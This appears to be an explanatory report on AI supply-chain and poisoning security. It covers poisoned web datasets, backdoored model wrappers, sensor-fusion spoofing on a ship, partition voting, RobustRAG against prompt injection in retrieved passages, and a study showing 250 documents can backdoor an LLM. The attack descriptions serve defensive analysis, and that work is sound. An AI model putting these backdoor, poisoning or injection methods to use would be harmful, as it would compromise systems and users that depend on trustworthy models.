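Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the user gets different images from the ones the curator saw. The six agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough control of such a data set to poison it for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the case of COYO-700M. Cesarano and Monperrus credit the $60 figure to Carlini and colleagues. They also cite an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which contaminating 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that learns to match images with text. In a collection of 700 million images, that share would be 70,000 images.

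These figures show that the attack is affordable, not that anyone has carried it out. Hashes are an effective defence. The curator publishes a hash of each image with its address, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. The user also loses some harmless images, because a website that resizes or recompresses an image changes its hash.

Hashing fails against a similar attack on sites that the public can edit. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can make false edits just before the snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to correct them. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. A digest doesn't reveal the edits, because the publisher computes it from a snapshot that already contains them. The agencies advise publishers to take snapshots at random times or over longer periods, and users to take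 only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

Neither attack could affect the Plymouth team's own recordings, but both are still possible on any web data used to train a model the team downloaded.

### An unaltered model in a modified wrapper

A model rarely runs alone. A program called a wrapper prepares its input and formats its output, using settings from a configuration file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left the model untouched and changed only these two parts. They hid a marker in the wrapper *W* and put two values, *a* and *h*, in the configuration file. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if both of these conditions were true:

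HMAC_*k*(marker) = *a* and SHA-256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*.

HMAC is a hash that only someone with the secret key *k* can compute, and *N* removes comments and extra spaces so that trivial edits don't change the hash. The configuration file contains only digests, so someone who inspects only that file finds no readable trigger.

The researchers tried this with 15 language and vision-language models, and the hidden condition worked correctly every time. In the main test on five models, the altered output was visible in 91% to 100% of cases. When they signed the model but not the wrapper or configuration file, it was visible in 75% to 82%. This drop is odd because signing files the attack never touches should make no difference, so the results are better evidence that the attack still works under partial signing than of how much each defence helps. The researchers also uploaded a demonstration to Hugging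 Face and GitHub without triggering a security warning.

Signing the whole release, including the wrapper and configuration, would block the attack, because any change to either file would invalidate the signature. Arif and colleagues reasoned this out and did not test it by experiment, but it is hard to dispute if the receiver accepts only the original publisher's signature. Otherwise, an attacker could republish the bundle under another name and validly sign all of it.

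The attack is less general than it may seem. The tests used harmless changes, such as an added banner, in place of real manipulation. The secret key also has to be present where the wrapper runs, which is easy for an attacker who hosts the application but harder if a stranger downloads the files. Malicious code in a wrapper is also an old problem, as the researchers acknowledge. On the Bauza, an equivalent attack would change the program that draws boxes on the operator's screen, and signing only the three YOLOv8 files would not detect that change.

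### Why a model's ancestry is hard to trace

Partial signing also happens by accident. Many people run a quantised model, a copy compressed by storing each number with fewer bits, but the developer's signature covers only the full-sized original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None recorded enough information for this, partly because the file format, GGUF, has no field for the software environment. Only 19 repositories stated which release of the compression tool they had used.

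The files can often be reproduced once missing details are supplied. In four repositories that disclosed their inputs, researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a common four-bit format from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each part, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and raised the model's prediction error by only 0.06%, so publishers could adopt it with little loss of accuracy.

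Repeating the compression and comparing the results is the only way to link a compressed model to the original. A signature from whoever compressed the model may be easier to obtain, but that person is usually not the developer and can just as validly sign a backdoored copy. Even an exact match shows only that the compression was not tampered with, and would not reveal a backdoor in the original.

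Compression is one step in a model's history. Cesarano and Monperrus give several reasons why models are harder to trace than ordinary software. Developers can merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one, so a model may inherit faults from several source models. These may belong to different organisations, which have commercial and legal reasons not to reveal their training data. People also often refer to a compressed or converted copy by the original's name. The history should also include release approval decisions, because changing a safety threshold can put a different model into service with no change to the data or code.

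In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the data set where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of those models because no system linked the data set to the models trained on it.

The ordinary software around a model is also large enough to be a problem. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and counted the packages they rely on. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, but following each package's own requirements leads to 11,508. Almost four more lines of code come with every line an operator chooses. An SBOM that lists only the direct dependencies would miss more than half of the packages.

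### Finding poisoned data by its source

In 2017 Baracaldo and colleagues proposed using provenance, which documents where data came from, to find poisoned training data. The owner sorts the training records into groups with a common origin, such as one sensor or one contributor. For each group, the owner trains one model with it and one without it, then compares them on test data. If the model does better without the group, the owner removes the whole group. Testing whole groups makes sense because an attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt all of its records, and a single bad record may have too little effect to notice.

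Suppose the Plymouth team had recordings from 40 voyages. It would need 41 training runs, one on all the data and 40 that each leave out one voyage, which is feasible for small detectors but not for large language models. It would also need a large test set. With 2,000 test images and 95% accuracy, each result has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and removing one voyage might easily change accuracy by less than that.

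The bigger weakness is that the method looks for lower accuracy, so it would miss a voyage that contains a well-made backdoor. An attacker who spreads bad records thinly over many voyages could also go unnoticed. Signed recordings make it harder to fake a record's origin, but not to corrupt several real sources. (A later section covers voting among models trained on separate parts of the data, and how few documents can poison a model.)

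### How widely organisations use these records

Adoption is furthest along for ordinary software. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received 334 responses. About 78% said their organisations had started to adopt SBOMs, with 44% in a pilot or limited phase, 25% reporting broad adoption and 9% reporting a mature, automated process. Adoption is probably lower across industry as a whole, because about 65% of the responses came from organisations with more than 250 employees and over 80% from companies directly affected by a new EU law that requires SBOMs. The most common difficulty, mentioned by 62%, was making SBOMs complete.

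Records for AI models are much less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found training data sets declared in the standard field for 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, and a base model named for 29.6%. Some developers may give this information elsewhere, and models trained from scratch have no base model to name. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs with an automatic tool for 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in every field that the format requires, but fields such as limitations and environmental information were often weak or empty. A formally valid AIBOM can therefore contain little that a security reviewer needs. Because the researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, their study measures how well developers document models, not how many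 developers use AIBOMs.

Adoption still lags even though both main formats have supported AI components since April 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the lag to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping inventories up to date.

Figures for model signing are scarcer. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face which found that developers rarely signed provenance information. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. Some tools now check the signature before a server starts the model, and at least one of them is in a commercial product.

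Many users therefore depend on the site that hosts the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and files in pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Scanning works on unsigned files and can find harmful content that a signature would not reveal. It cannot replace signatures, because a scanner that looks for malicious code cannot detect that someone has swapped the model for one that contains no such code but misclassifies buoys as tankers.

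## Checking one sensor or source against another

Source redundancy means using several separate sources of information about the same fact, so that people or software can check one against another. For example, a camera model that labels buoys as tankers can pass every check on its files, but an operator who compares its labels with radar may notice that the echoes are too small for tankers, even without knowing what caused the error. Source redundancy works while the system is in use and can expose a spoofed signal, an evasion attack or a backdoor, as long as the attack leaves at least one source unaffected.

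### Several sources or several models

Running several models on one input and averaging their outputs is a different defence, which machine-learning specialists call an ensemble. An ensemble can help when an altered image fools some models and not others, but it can't help when the input itself is false. Five models reading the Bauza's AIS display would all report a spoofed tanker, and so would their average. Walter and colleagues draw the same line. Their system runs one model for each source and then compares the results. (The next section covers voting among models trained on separate data.)

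Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors, and the stage at which it happens matters for security. Data-level fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before a model makes any detection. Feature-level fusion merges the internal representations that a neural network computes from each sensor's data. Decision-level fusion runs a separate model on each sensor's data and then matches the detections. Only decision-level fusion leaves separate results to compare, because the other two produce a single result that can hide a conflict between the sensors.

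Engineers usually combine sensors to improve accuracy. A camera gives detail, while radar measures distance and works in fog. Walter and colleagues found that most research on sensor fusion at sea aims to improve accuracy and doesn't consider attackers.

### How the Plymouth system scores a contact

Walter and colleagues call their approach the Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) method. Developers first list the threats to their system, then add sources diverse enough that an attacker would have to manipulate several at once. On the Bauza, the software runs three checks on the contacts that the camera, radar and AIS detectors report:

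1. The source check asks whether the other sensors that should detect the contact also detect it.
2. The position check asks whether the matching detections are in the same place.
3. The size check asks whether the ship's size in the AIS message fits the size of the radar echo.

The position check is harder than it sounds, because radar shows the sea from above and the camera shows it from the deck. The software converts between the two views with a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix **H** that maps points on one plane to points on another. For a point (*x*, *y*) on the radar display, it computes

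(*u*, *v*, *w*) = **H** · (*x*, *y*, 1),

and the matching point in the camera image is (*u*/*w*, *v*/*w*). This is exact only for points on a flat surface, which the sea roughly is, and a rolling vessel adds further error. The software therefore uses a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on each contact, so that a near match counts for more than a distant one. A simpler option is to divide both views into sectors and check whether the contacts fall into corresponding ones.

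The size check uses a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. It takes features such as the ship's reported length and the size of the echo, and labels the pair as plausible or anomalous. Walter and colleagues added it because, in their attack tests, they had fooled a basic fusion system by combining false AIS messages with a small object such as a buoy. The reported position then matches the echo's position, but a buoy's echo is too small for a ship reported as a tanker.

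Each check changes the confidence score *C* by a fixed amount *δ*:

new *C* = *C* + *δ* · *s*, clamped to the range 0–1.

Here *s* is +1 if the contact passes and −1 if it fails. Clamping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The developer chooses *δ* for each check. The system shows the final score to the operator and leaves the contact on the screen.

The table gives worked examples for three contacts, using illustrative starting scores. Every check uses *δ* = 0.3, which Walter and colleagues mention as an example.

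| Contact | Start | After source check | After position check | After size check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ferry, on radar and AIS | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False AIS tanker, no radar echo | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| False AIS tanker with a buoy at its position | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The ferry and the simple false tanker get the right scores. The tanker with the buoy does not, because the two checks it passes almost cancel the size check it fails. Its score ends at 0.70, barely below its starting value, although the size check is meant to catch this attack. A developer could give the size check more weight. An adjustment above 0.7 would push this contact's score below 0.3, the detectors' default threshold for reporting anything. Walter and colleagues advise penalising some kinds of behaviour more than others, but leave the values to the developer.

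There is also an inconsistency in how the paper clamps the score. Its algorithm clamps after every check, whereas its final formula adds up all the adjustments and clamps once. Take a contact that starts at 0.9, passes the first check and fails the other two. The algorithm gives

0.9 + 0.3 → 1.0, then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4,

while the formula gives

0.9 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6.

If an operator used 0.5 as a cut-off, the two versions would lead to opposite decisions. Clamping after every check also makes the score depend on the order of the checks, since the same contact would end at 0.6 if the check it passed came last. Clamping once avoids that, but it would leave the tanker with the buoy at 1.00 instead of 0.70. Anyone who rebuilds the system has to choose one version and test it.

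### The four experiments

Walter and colleagues compared their method with the same detectors used alone. They measured loss as the average squared difference between the confidence score and the true value, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A perfect loss is 0. A loss of 0.513 on false contacts means the detectors typically gave those contacts a confidence of about 0.72.

| Experiment | Test cases | Loss, detectors alone | Loss, DFCR method | Reduction |
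|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Altered pixels (perturbation) | 100 | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Adversarial patch | Not given | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 100 | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 100 | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 100 | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

In the first experiment all the contacts were real, and the method raised the average confidence in them from about 0.62 to 0.75. But the gap between the smallest and largest error also grew, from 0.62 to 0.77, so at least one real contact must have ended with a confidence of 0.23 or less. The detectors report nothing below 0.3 at their default setting, so the checks probably lowered the confidence in that contact.

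In the perturbation attack, an evolutionary algorithm altered the pixels of an image over 50 to 500 rounds, keeping the changes that made the AIS and radar detectors most confident in contacts that didn't exist. It needed the detectors' scores but no knowledge of their internals. JPEG compression, which blurs away small changes, was the best defence in this experiment. It reduced the loss to 0.195 and did better than the whole set of cross-checks. Walter and colleagues object that compression helps only against this type of attack, gives less consistent results and can erase small, distant boats. These are fair points, and they suggest using both defences together where image quality allows it.

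The patch experiment attacked only the camera detector, this time with full knowledge of the model. The DFCR method reduced every false contact to zero, whereas adversarial training with 197 additional patches reduced the loss only to 0.199. Walter and colleagues think the method succeeded largely because neither radar nor AIS confirmed the false contacts. Redundancy should work this way, but a crude rule that rejects anything that only the camera detects would have scored just as well.

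The spoofing results are weaker than the "up to 100%" in the paper's abstract suggests. Walter and colleagues argue that more false contacts improve the system's performance by giving it more information to check. The change from three contacts to five fits this explanation, but the reduction in loss fell from 100% with one contact to 20% with three. A likely reason is that a single false contact has nothing to match, while a false AIS signal and a false radar echo in the same scene can confirm each other.

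The method took 0.278 seconds on average to process its input, compared with 0.098 seconds for the detectors alone. A vessel at 10 knots moves about 1.4 metres in 0.278 seconds, so the delay is harmless at sea if the on-board computer is as fast as the test machine. The researchers point out that an attacker might flood the screen with contacts to overload the matching software.

### Gaps in the tests

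The three sources come from separate sensors, but all three detectors receive the same combined image. An intruder who controls the program that builds this image can draw a tanker in all three views, in matching positions and sizes. The perturbation attack exploited the same weakness on a smaller scale by changing the AIS and radar displays together, which may be why the method did much worse against it than against patches. Giving each detector its own feed from its own sensor would remove this weakness.

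The system may also lose confidence in a real boat that only the camera detects. Many small boats carry no AIS transmitter, and a kayak or a wooden dinghy can be hard to find on radar. Walter and colleagues intend the checks to penalise a missing detection only when the system had reason to expect one, as with a large ship within radar range. But in their formula *s* can only be +1 or −1, with no neutral value for a check that doesn't apply. Allowing *s* = 0 would be an easy improvement. The patch experiment should also have included real boats without AIS or radar contacts, to see whether the system could tell them from false ones.

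The attacks all created false ships rather than hiding real ones. Suppose someone paints a boat so that the camera detector misses it, and switches off its AIS. The radar detector still finds it with a confidence of 0.6. If the boat then fails the source and position checks, losing 0.3 for each, its score drops to zero. A system tuned to reject false contacts could therefore help an attacker stay hidden. Jamming the radar could have a similar effect on real ships that need a radar echo to be confirmed.

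The attacks were designed to fool the individual detectors, whereas an attacker adapting to the defence would try to raise the final DFCR score. The experiments also didn't test poisoning or privacy attacks. Walter and colleagues argue that radar would expose a camera model with a backdoor, which is plausible if the backdoor affects only that model. Cross-checking sensors wouldn't prevent privacy attacks.

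### Attacks on fused sensors in road vehicles

Researchers have studied self-driving cars far more than ships. Many of these cars combine cameras and radar with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on such vehicles and found only six that attacked the fusion stage, where data from the sensors is combined. Sixteen proposed a defence based on several sensors, usually without showing that it would stop the attack they studied.

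Existing tests are discouraging for models that merge sensors early. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-and-lidar models through the camera alone, because a printed patch is cheaper than laser equipment. They worked out which parts of the image most influenced each model, then designed patches for those parts. A patch attached to an object reduced the model's confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. Two of the models were sensitive to the whole scene, so a patch on the road could hide objects near it. For those two, mean average precision, a 0-to-1 score lowered by missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.824 to 0.353.

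The lidar data were correct throughout these attacks, but the models still failed because they combined the altered camera features with the lidar features before detection. The attacker needed access to the model's internals, or a good copy of the model, to design the patches.

Radar does not necessarily help more. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with eight kinds of camera distortion and three kinds of radar corruption. The table shows results for CRN, a detector, and Cam&mmWave, a model that estimates distances. CRN's score on clean data differs between the camera and radar experiments, so the percentage changes are the fairer comparison.

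| Model and measure | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, mean average precision | Strong vertical blur on the camera | 0.473 | 0.354 | −25% |
| CRN, mean average precision | 50% extra false radar points | 0.575 | 0.537 | −7% |
| Cam&mmWave, average distance error | Strong vertical blur on the camera | 2.04 | 10.42 | +412% |
| Cam&mmWave, average distance error | 200% error in radar distances | 2.04 | 2.31 | +13% |

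Zhou and colleagues explain the results in the radar rows mainly by how little the models rely on radar, so the results are less reassuring than they may seem. Some of the detectors first propose objects from the camera image and then discard radar points that don't fit. This limits the damage from false radar points, but it also limits how much accurate ones can make up for a bad image. The distortions were also simulated, general-purpose and applied to one sensor at a time, so a targeted attack on the radar might do more harm.

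Attackers can also try to make the sensors agree. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes three such attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues developed the frustum attack, which places false lidar points along the line of sight to an object in the camera image. These points still fit the image because a box around the object fixes its direction but not its distance. The attack worked on all eight algorithms tested, including ones that used both sensors. Other researchers 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar together, and a third group designed a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once.

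In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who projects an infrared image for the camera and injects matching points into the lidar. The system detected the false car or pedestrian in the intended place in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). Khan and Hasan inserted the false data directly into recordings and did not build the attack equipment. A real attacker would have to keep both signals aligned with a moving car, to within about a tenth of a second. The 85.5% is therefore better evidence of what happens after successful spoofing than of how easily someone could spoof the sensors on a road. It is also unclear how much the false image contributed, because Khan, Islam and Hasan list the detector used, PointPillars, among those that work from lidar points.

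Sensors can share a weakness even when nobody touches their data. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the timestamps that a car uses to match camera images with lidar scans. The software accepts a pair if

|*t*_camera − *t*_lidar| ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is the largest time difference it allows. An attacker who has broken into the car's internal network can put a new timestamp on an old scan, and the software then combines two different moments. Delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced a detector's mean average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. A three-frame delay of the camera reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. In a driving simulator, the attack caused collisions and sudden braking for no reason.

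The same delay would matter less on the Bauza. In a tenth of a second, a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres, while a ship at 10 knots moves half a metre, so an attacker would need a delay of many seconds to separate a ship's radar echo from its camera image. However, the published position check would not detect a frozen radar display until the ships had moved far enough from their displayed positions.

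### Defences for fused sensors

Few defences come with strong measurements. *COMMIT* (2024) calculates a guaranteed minimum performance under any attack within a stated limit. One of its tests covered rotations of up to a given angle. The first figure in each cell is the guaranteed rate of detection at an 80% threshold, and the second is the guaranteed rate of sufficiently accurate bounding boxes at a 50% threshold.

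| Largest rotation | Camera model | Lidar model | Model using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 76% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 89% / 100% |
| 15° | 76% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 66% / 87% |
| 20° | 76% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 50% / 69% |

The camera model could guarantee detection but not position, and the lidar model the reverse. The combined model guaranteed some of both, but its detection rate at 15° and 20° was lower than the camera model's. The guarantee also doesn't extend to patches or spoofed signals, which are much more complex than rotations.

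Another approach is to look for disagreements between sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) covers attacks that use mirrors to create false lidar objects or hide real ones. It proposes checking lidar against a thermal camera, which would show only the background where lidar reports a false object, because that object has no temperature of its own. It also warns that an ordinary camera misses real obstacles in the dark, so software that rejected every lidar detection without a matching camera image would discard those obstacles.

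Two existing checks are PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's motion fits its label, and PhyScout, which looks for conflicts between sensors. Shahriar and colleagues argue that neither would reliably detect a slightly delayed scan, because the objects in it are real and move normally. A defence against this attack has to authenticate the timestamps.

The most recent proposals go further but have less evidence behind them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a system estimate each sensor's reliability, compare sensors with one another, give less weight to suspect ones and switch to a safe fallback when a sensor fails badly. They based this advice on the weaknesses they measured and did not build or test such a system.

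*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which concerns malware inside a lidar, treats comparison between sensors as a secondary defence. It puts protecting the sensor first, by signing its internal software and checking the signature at start-up, then regularly checking that the sensor is still running approved code. This order makes sense where an owner can insist on it, because a compromised sensor can keep producing believable data. These protections aren't enough for AIS, because an uncompromised receiver will still accept a false message from another transmitter.

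### When redundancy helps

Redundancy requires each sensor's data to take a separate path from the world to the point of comparison. The Bauza's combined image fails this condition, as does a shared clock that an attacker can change. AIS messages give a ship's absolute position, whereas radar measures the ship's distance and direction from the Bauza, so comparing them also requires the Bauza's own position from satellite navigation. An attacker who falsified that position could make every real AIS contact disagree with its radar echo. Adding a fourth sensor that depends on the same component would help very little, as in the earlier calculation with a shared weakness.

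The sources should also rely on different physics. Fog degrades the images from two cameras of the same type, and the same painted pattern may cause errors in both. Radar doesn't respond to paint, and a thermal camera responds to heat instead of visible colour. AIS measures nothing and only passes on what the other ship's transmitter reports. It is useful for finding out a ship's name and destination, but it should count for less than radar when deciding whether a ship is there.

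Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the sources disagree. A single confidence score conflates whether there is something to avoid with whether it is what it appears to be. The following illustrative rules separate these questions for the Bauza.

| Camera | Radar | AIS | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Large echo | Tanker | Real tanker, or an attack on all three | Treat as a tanker |
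| Nothing | Nothing | Tanker | False message, or a radar fault in fog | Mark as unconfirmed, test the radar, keep clear if there is room |
| Nothing | Small echo | Tanker | False message and a buoy | Avoid the echo, distrust the identity |
| Ship | Nothing | Nothing | Small boat, patch or backdoor | Slow down and ask the operator to look |

The rules favour caution because a collision is much worse than an unnecessary detour. If it is 1,000 times as bad, avoiding a contact is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 1 in 1,000. By that standard, reducing an unconfirmed contact to a confidence of zero is a mistake unless the operator can still see it and knows why the score is low. An attacker could exploit this caution by broadcasting one false ship after another to drive the Bauza off its route. So after several unconfirmed contacts in a short time, the software should stop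 changing course for AIS messages alone and alert the operator to a possible attack.

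## Limiting what any one data source can change

Comparing the Bauza's sensors works because a false AIS message can't alter the radar echo. Developers can similarly split training data and reference documents by source, compute an answer from each part, and combine the answers so that a few bad parts can't change the result.

This method makes no assumption about what the bad items look like, whereas a filter that removes unusual records does. Its mathematical guarantee holds even against attackers who know the defence in full, provided they can reach only a limited number of parts.

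### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the idea to classifiers, in three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training item to one of *k* parts. The choice depends only on the item's own content, so adding or removing one item never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All *k* models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

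Adding or removing one training item changes one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then after *r* such changes the count is

*n*₁ − *r* against *n*₂ + *r*.

Suppose 50 models vote 33 to 17. Seven altered votes make it 26 to 24, which leaves the result unchanged. An eighth makes it 25 to 25, and the fixed list decides. The number of changes that can't alter the result is therefore

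⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Here that gives seven or eight. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only three or four edited images.

The proof applies to any fixed input, including one with a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks that need poisoned training data to work.

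The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three sets of images. "Changes withstood" is the number of training images that can be added or removed with the vote still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images. The training times are for one graphics processor, calculated by multiplying the time per part by the number of parts.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Training time |
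|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

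Recognizing digits is an easy task, so the results on photographs are a better guide for the Bauza's camera. Protecting against nine changes in 50,000 photographs, or 0.018% of the data, leaves accuracy at only 70%. Splitting the data into more parts allows a bigger lead in the vote, but each model then learns from fewer examples. On the photographs and road signs, the extra parts reduced both accuracy and robustness.

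Training is feasible at this scale, but every input has to pass through every model. If the Bauza ran 50 versions of each detector one after another, a step that now takes 0.098 seconds would take about five seconds.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Levine and Feizi's second method lets every model learn general features from all the images, but gives each model only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote on the photographs was 89.0% accurate and, for half of the test images, withstood 392 changed training labels. This method would suit the bribed labeller case, as long as the Plymouth team could trust the recordings themselves.

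Later work has refined the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each item in several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models' internals to measure how far changed labels could affect them. There may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, the original method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

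### Answering from each retrieved passage separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from passages that a search engine has just found. An attacker can influence the answer without touching the training data by getting a false passage into the search results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. In its standard setting, the model answers the question once for each of the top ten passages, using only that passage, so one bad passage can spoil only one answer.

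Combining written answers is harder than counting votes, because two correct answers may use different words. RobustRAG has two ways of doing it:

- The keyword method counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to answer from the remaining keywords alone. If all ten passages produce a short answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them.
- The decoding method builds one answer a token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. A single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

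The guarantee is easiest to derive for multiple-choice questions. An attacker who inserts *b* passages pushes out the *b* lowest-ranked genuine ones. The other 10 − *b* genuine passages vote as before, and the attacker can add at most *b* votes to the runner-up. The winner is safe if it leads by more than *b* among those remaining passages. With one inserted passage, a 6 to 3 lead is safe, but a 5 to 4 lead could become a tie.

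Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on several models and data sets. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 100 short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, with one bad passage in ten. In the attack test, that passage contained a prompt injection.

| Method | Correct, no attack | Guaranteed correct | Correct under prompt injection | Gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | None | 1% | 97% |
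| RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 12% |
| RobustRAG, decoding | 61% | 31% | 59% | 5% |

The keyword method answers 34% of the questions correctly whatever the attacker writes in that passage. The prompt injection test used one particular attack, so the method's accuracy against the best possible attack is somewhere between 34% and 64%. With only 100 questions, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

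The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in timing tests with another model, Mistral-7B. The guarantee weakens as the number of bad passages rises and disappears when five of the ten are bad. The defence is a poor fit for questions that require facts from several passages, because it answers from one passage at a time. Xiang and colleagues left those questions to future work.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) presents a later method with a similar guarantee and includes newer models such as GPT-5-mini. By default, it retrieves eight passages and poisons 20% of them, rounded down, which is again one passage.

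### Voting on generated text

Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't transfer directly to language models. Its guarantee covers one choice from a fixed list, but a language model makes a long series of choices, each depending on the ones before. If an attacker changes the third token, a guarantee for the tenth no longer applies, because the models are continuing a different sentence.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to deal with this. It also distinguishes *stability*, a guarantee that the attacker can't change the text at all, from *validity*, a guarantee that the attacker can't cause a specified harmful output. Validity often matters more, because many changes in wording are harmless.

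For example, suppose an assistant is about to make a payment and 50 models vote on the next token. The correct token gets 30 votes, a harmless alternative gets 15 and a harmful one gets 5. If eight votes switched from the correct token to the harmless alternative, the alternative would win by 23 to 22. The harmful token would need 13 of the correct token's votes to win, by 18 to 17.

Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an AI agent's calls to software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the data set. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, splitting the data among many models and having them vote reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for each answer is still slow. Ghitu and Wicker speed it up by training only part of each model separately, but this weakens the guarantee. They also focus on data used to adapt a model after its general training,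 so a backdoor in a starting model shared by all the voting models could still affect every vote.

### The 250-document study

That general training, or pretraining, uses huge amounts of public text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this assumption by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

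Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

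The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers adapted existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

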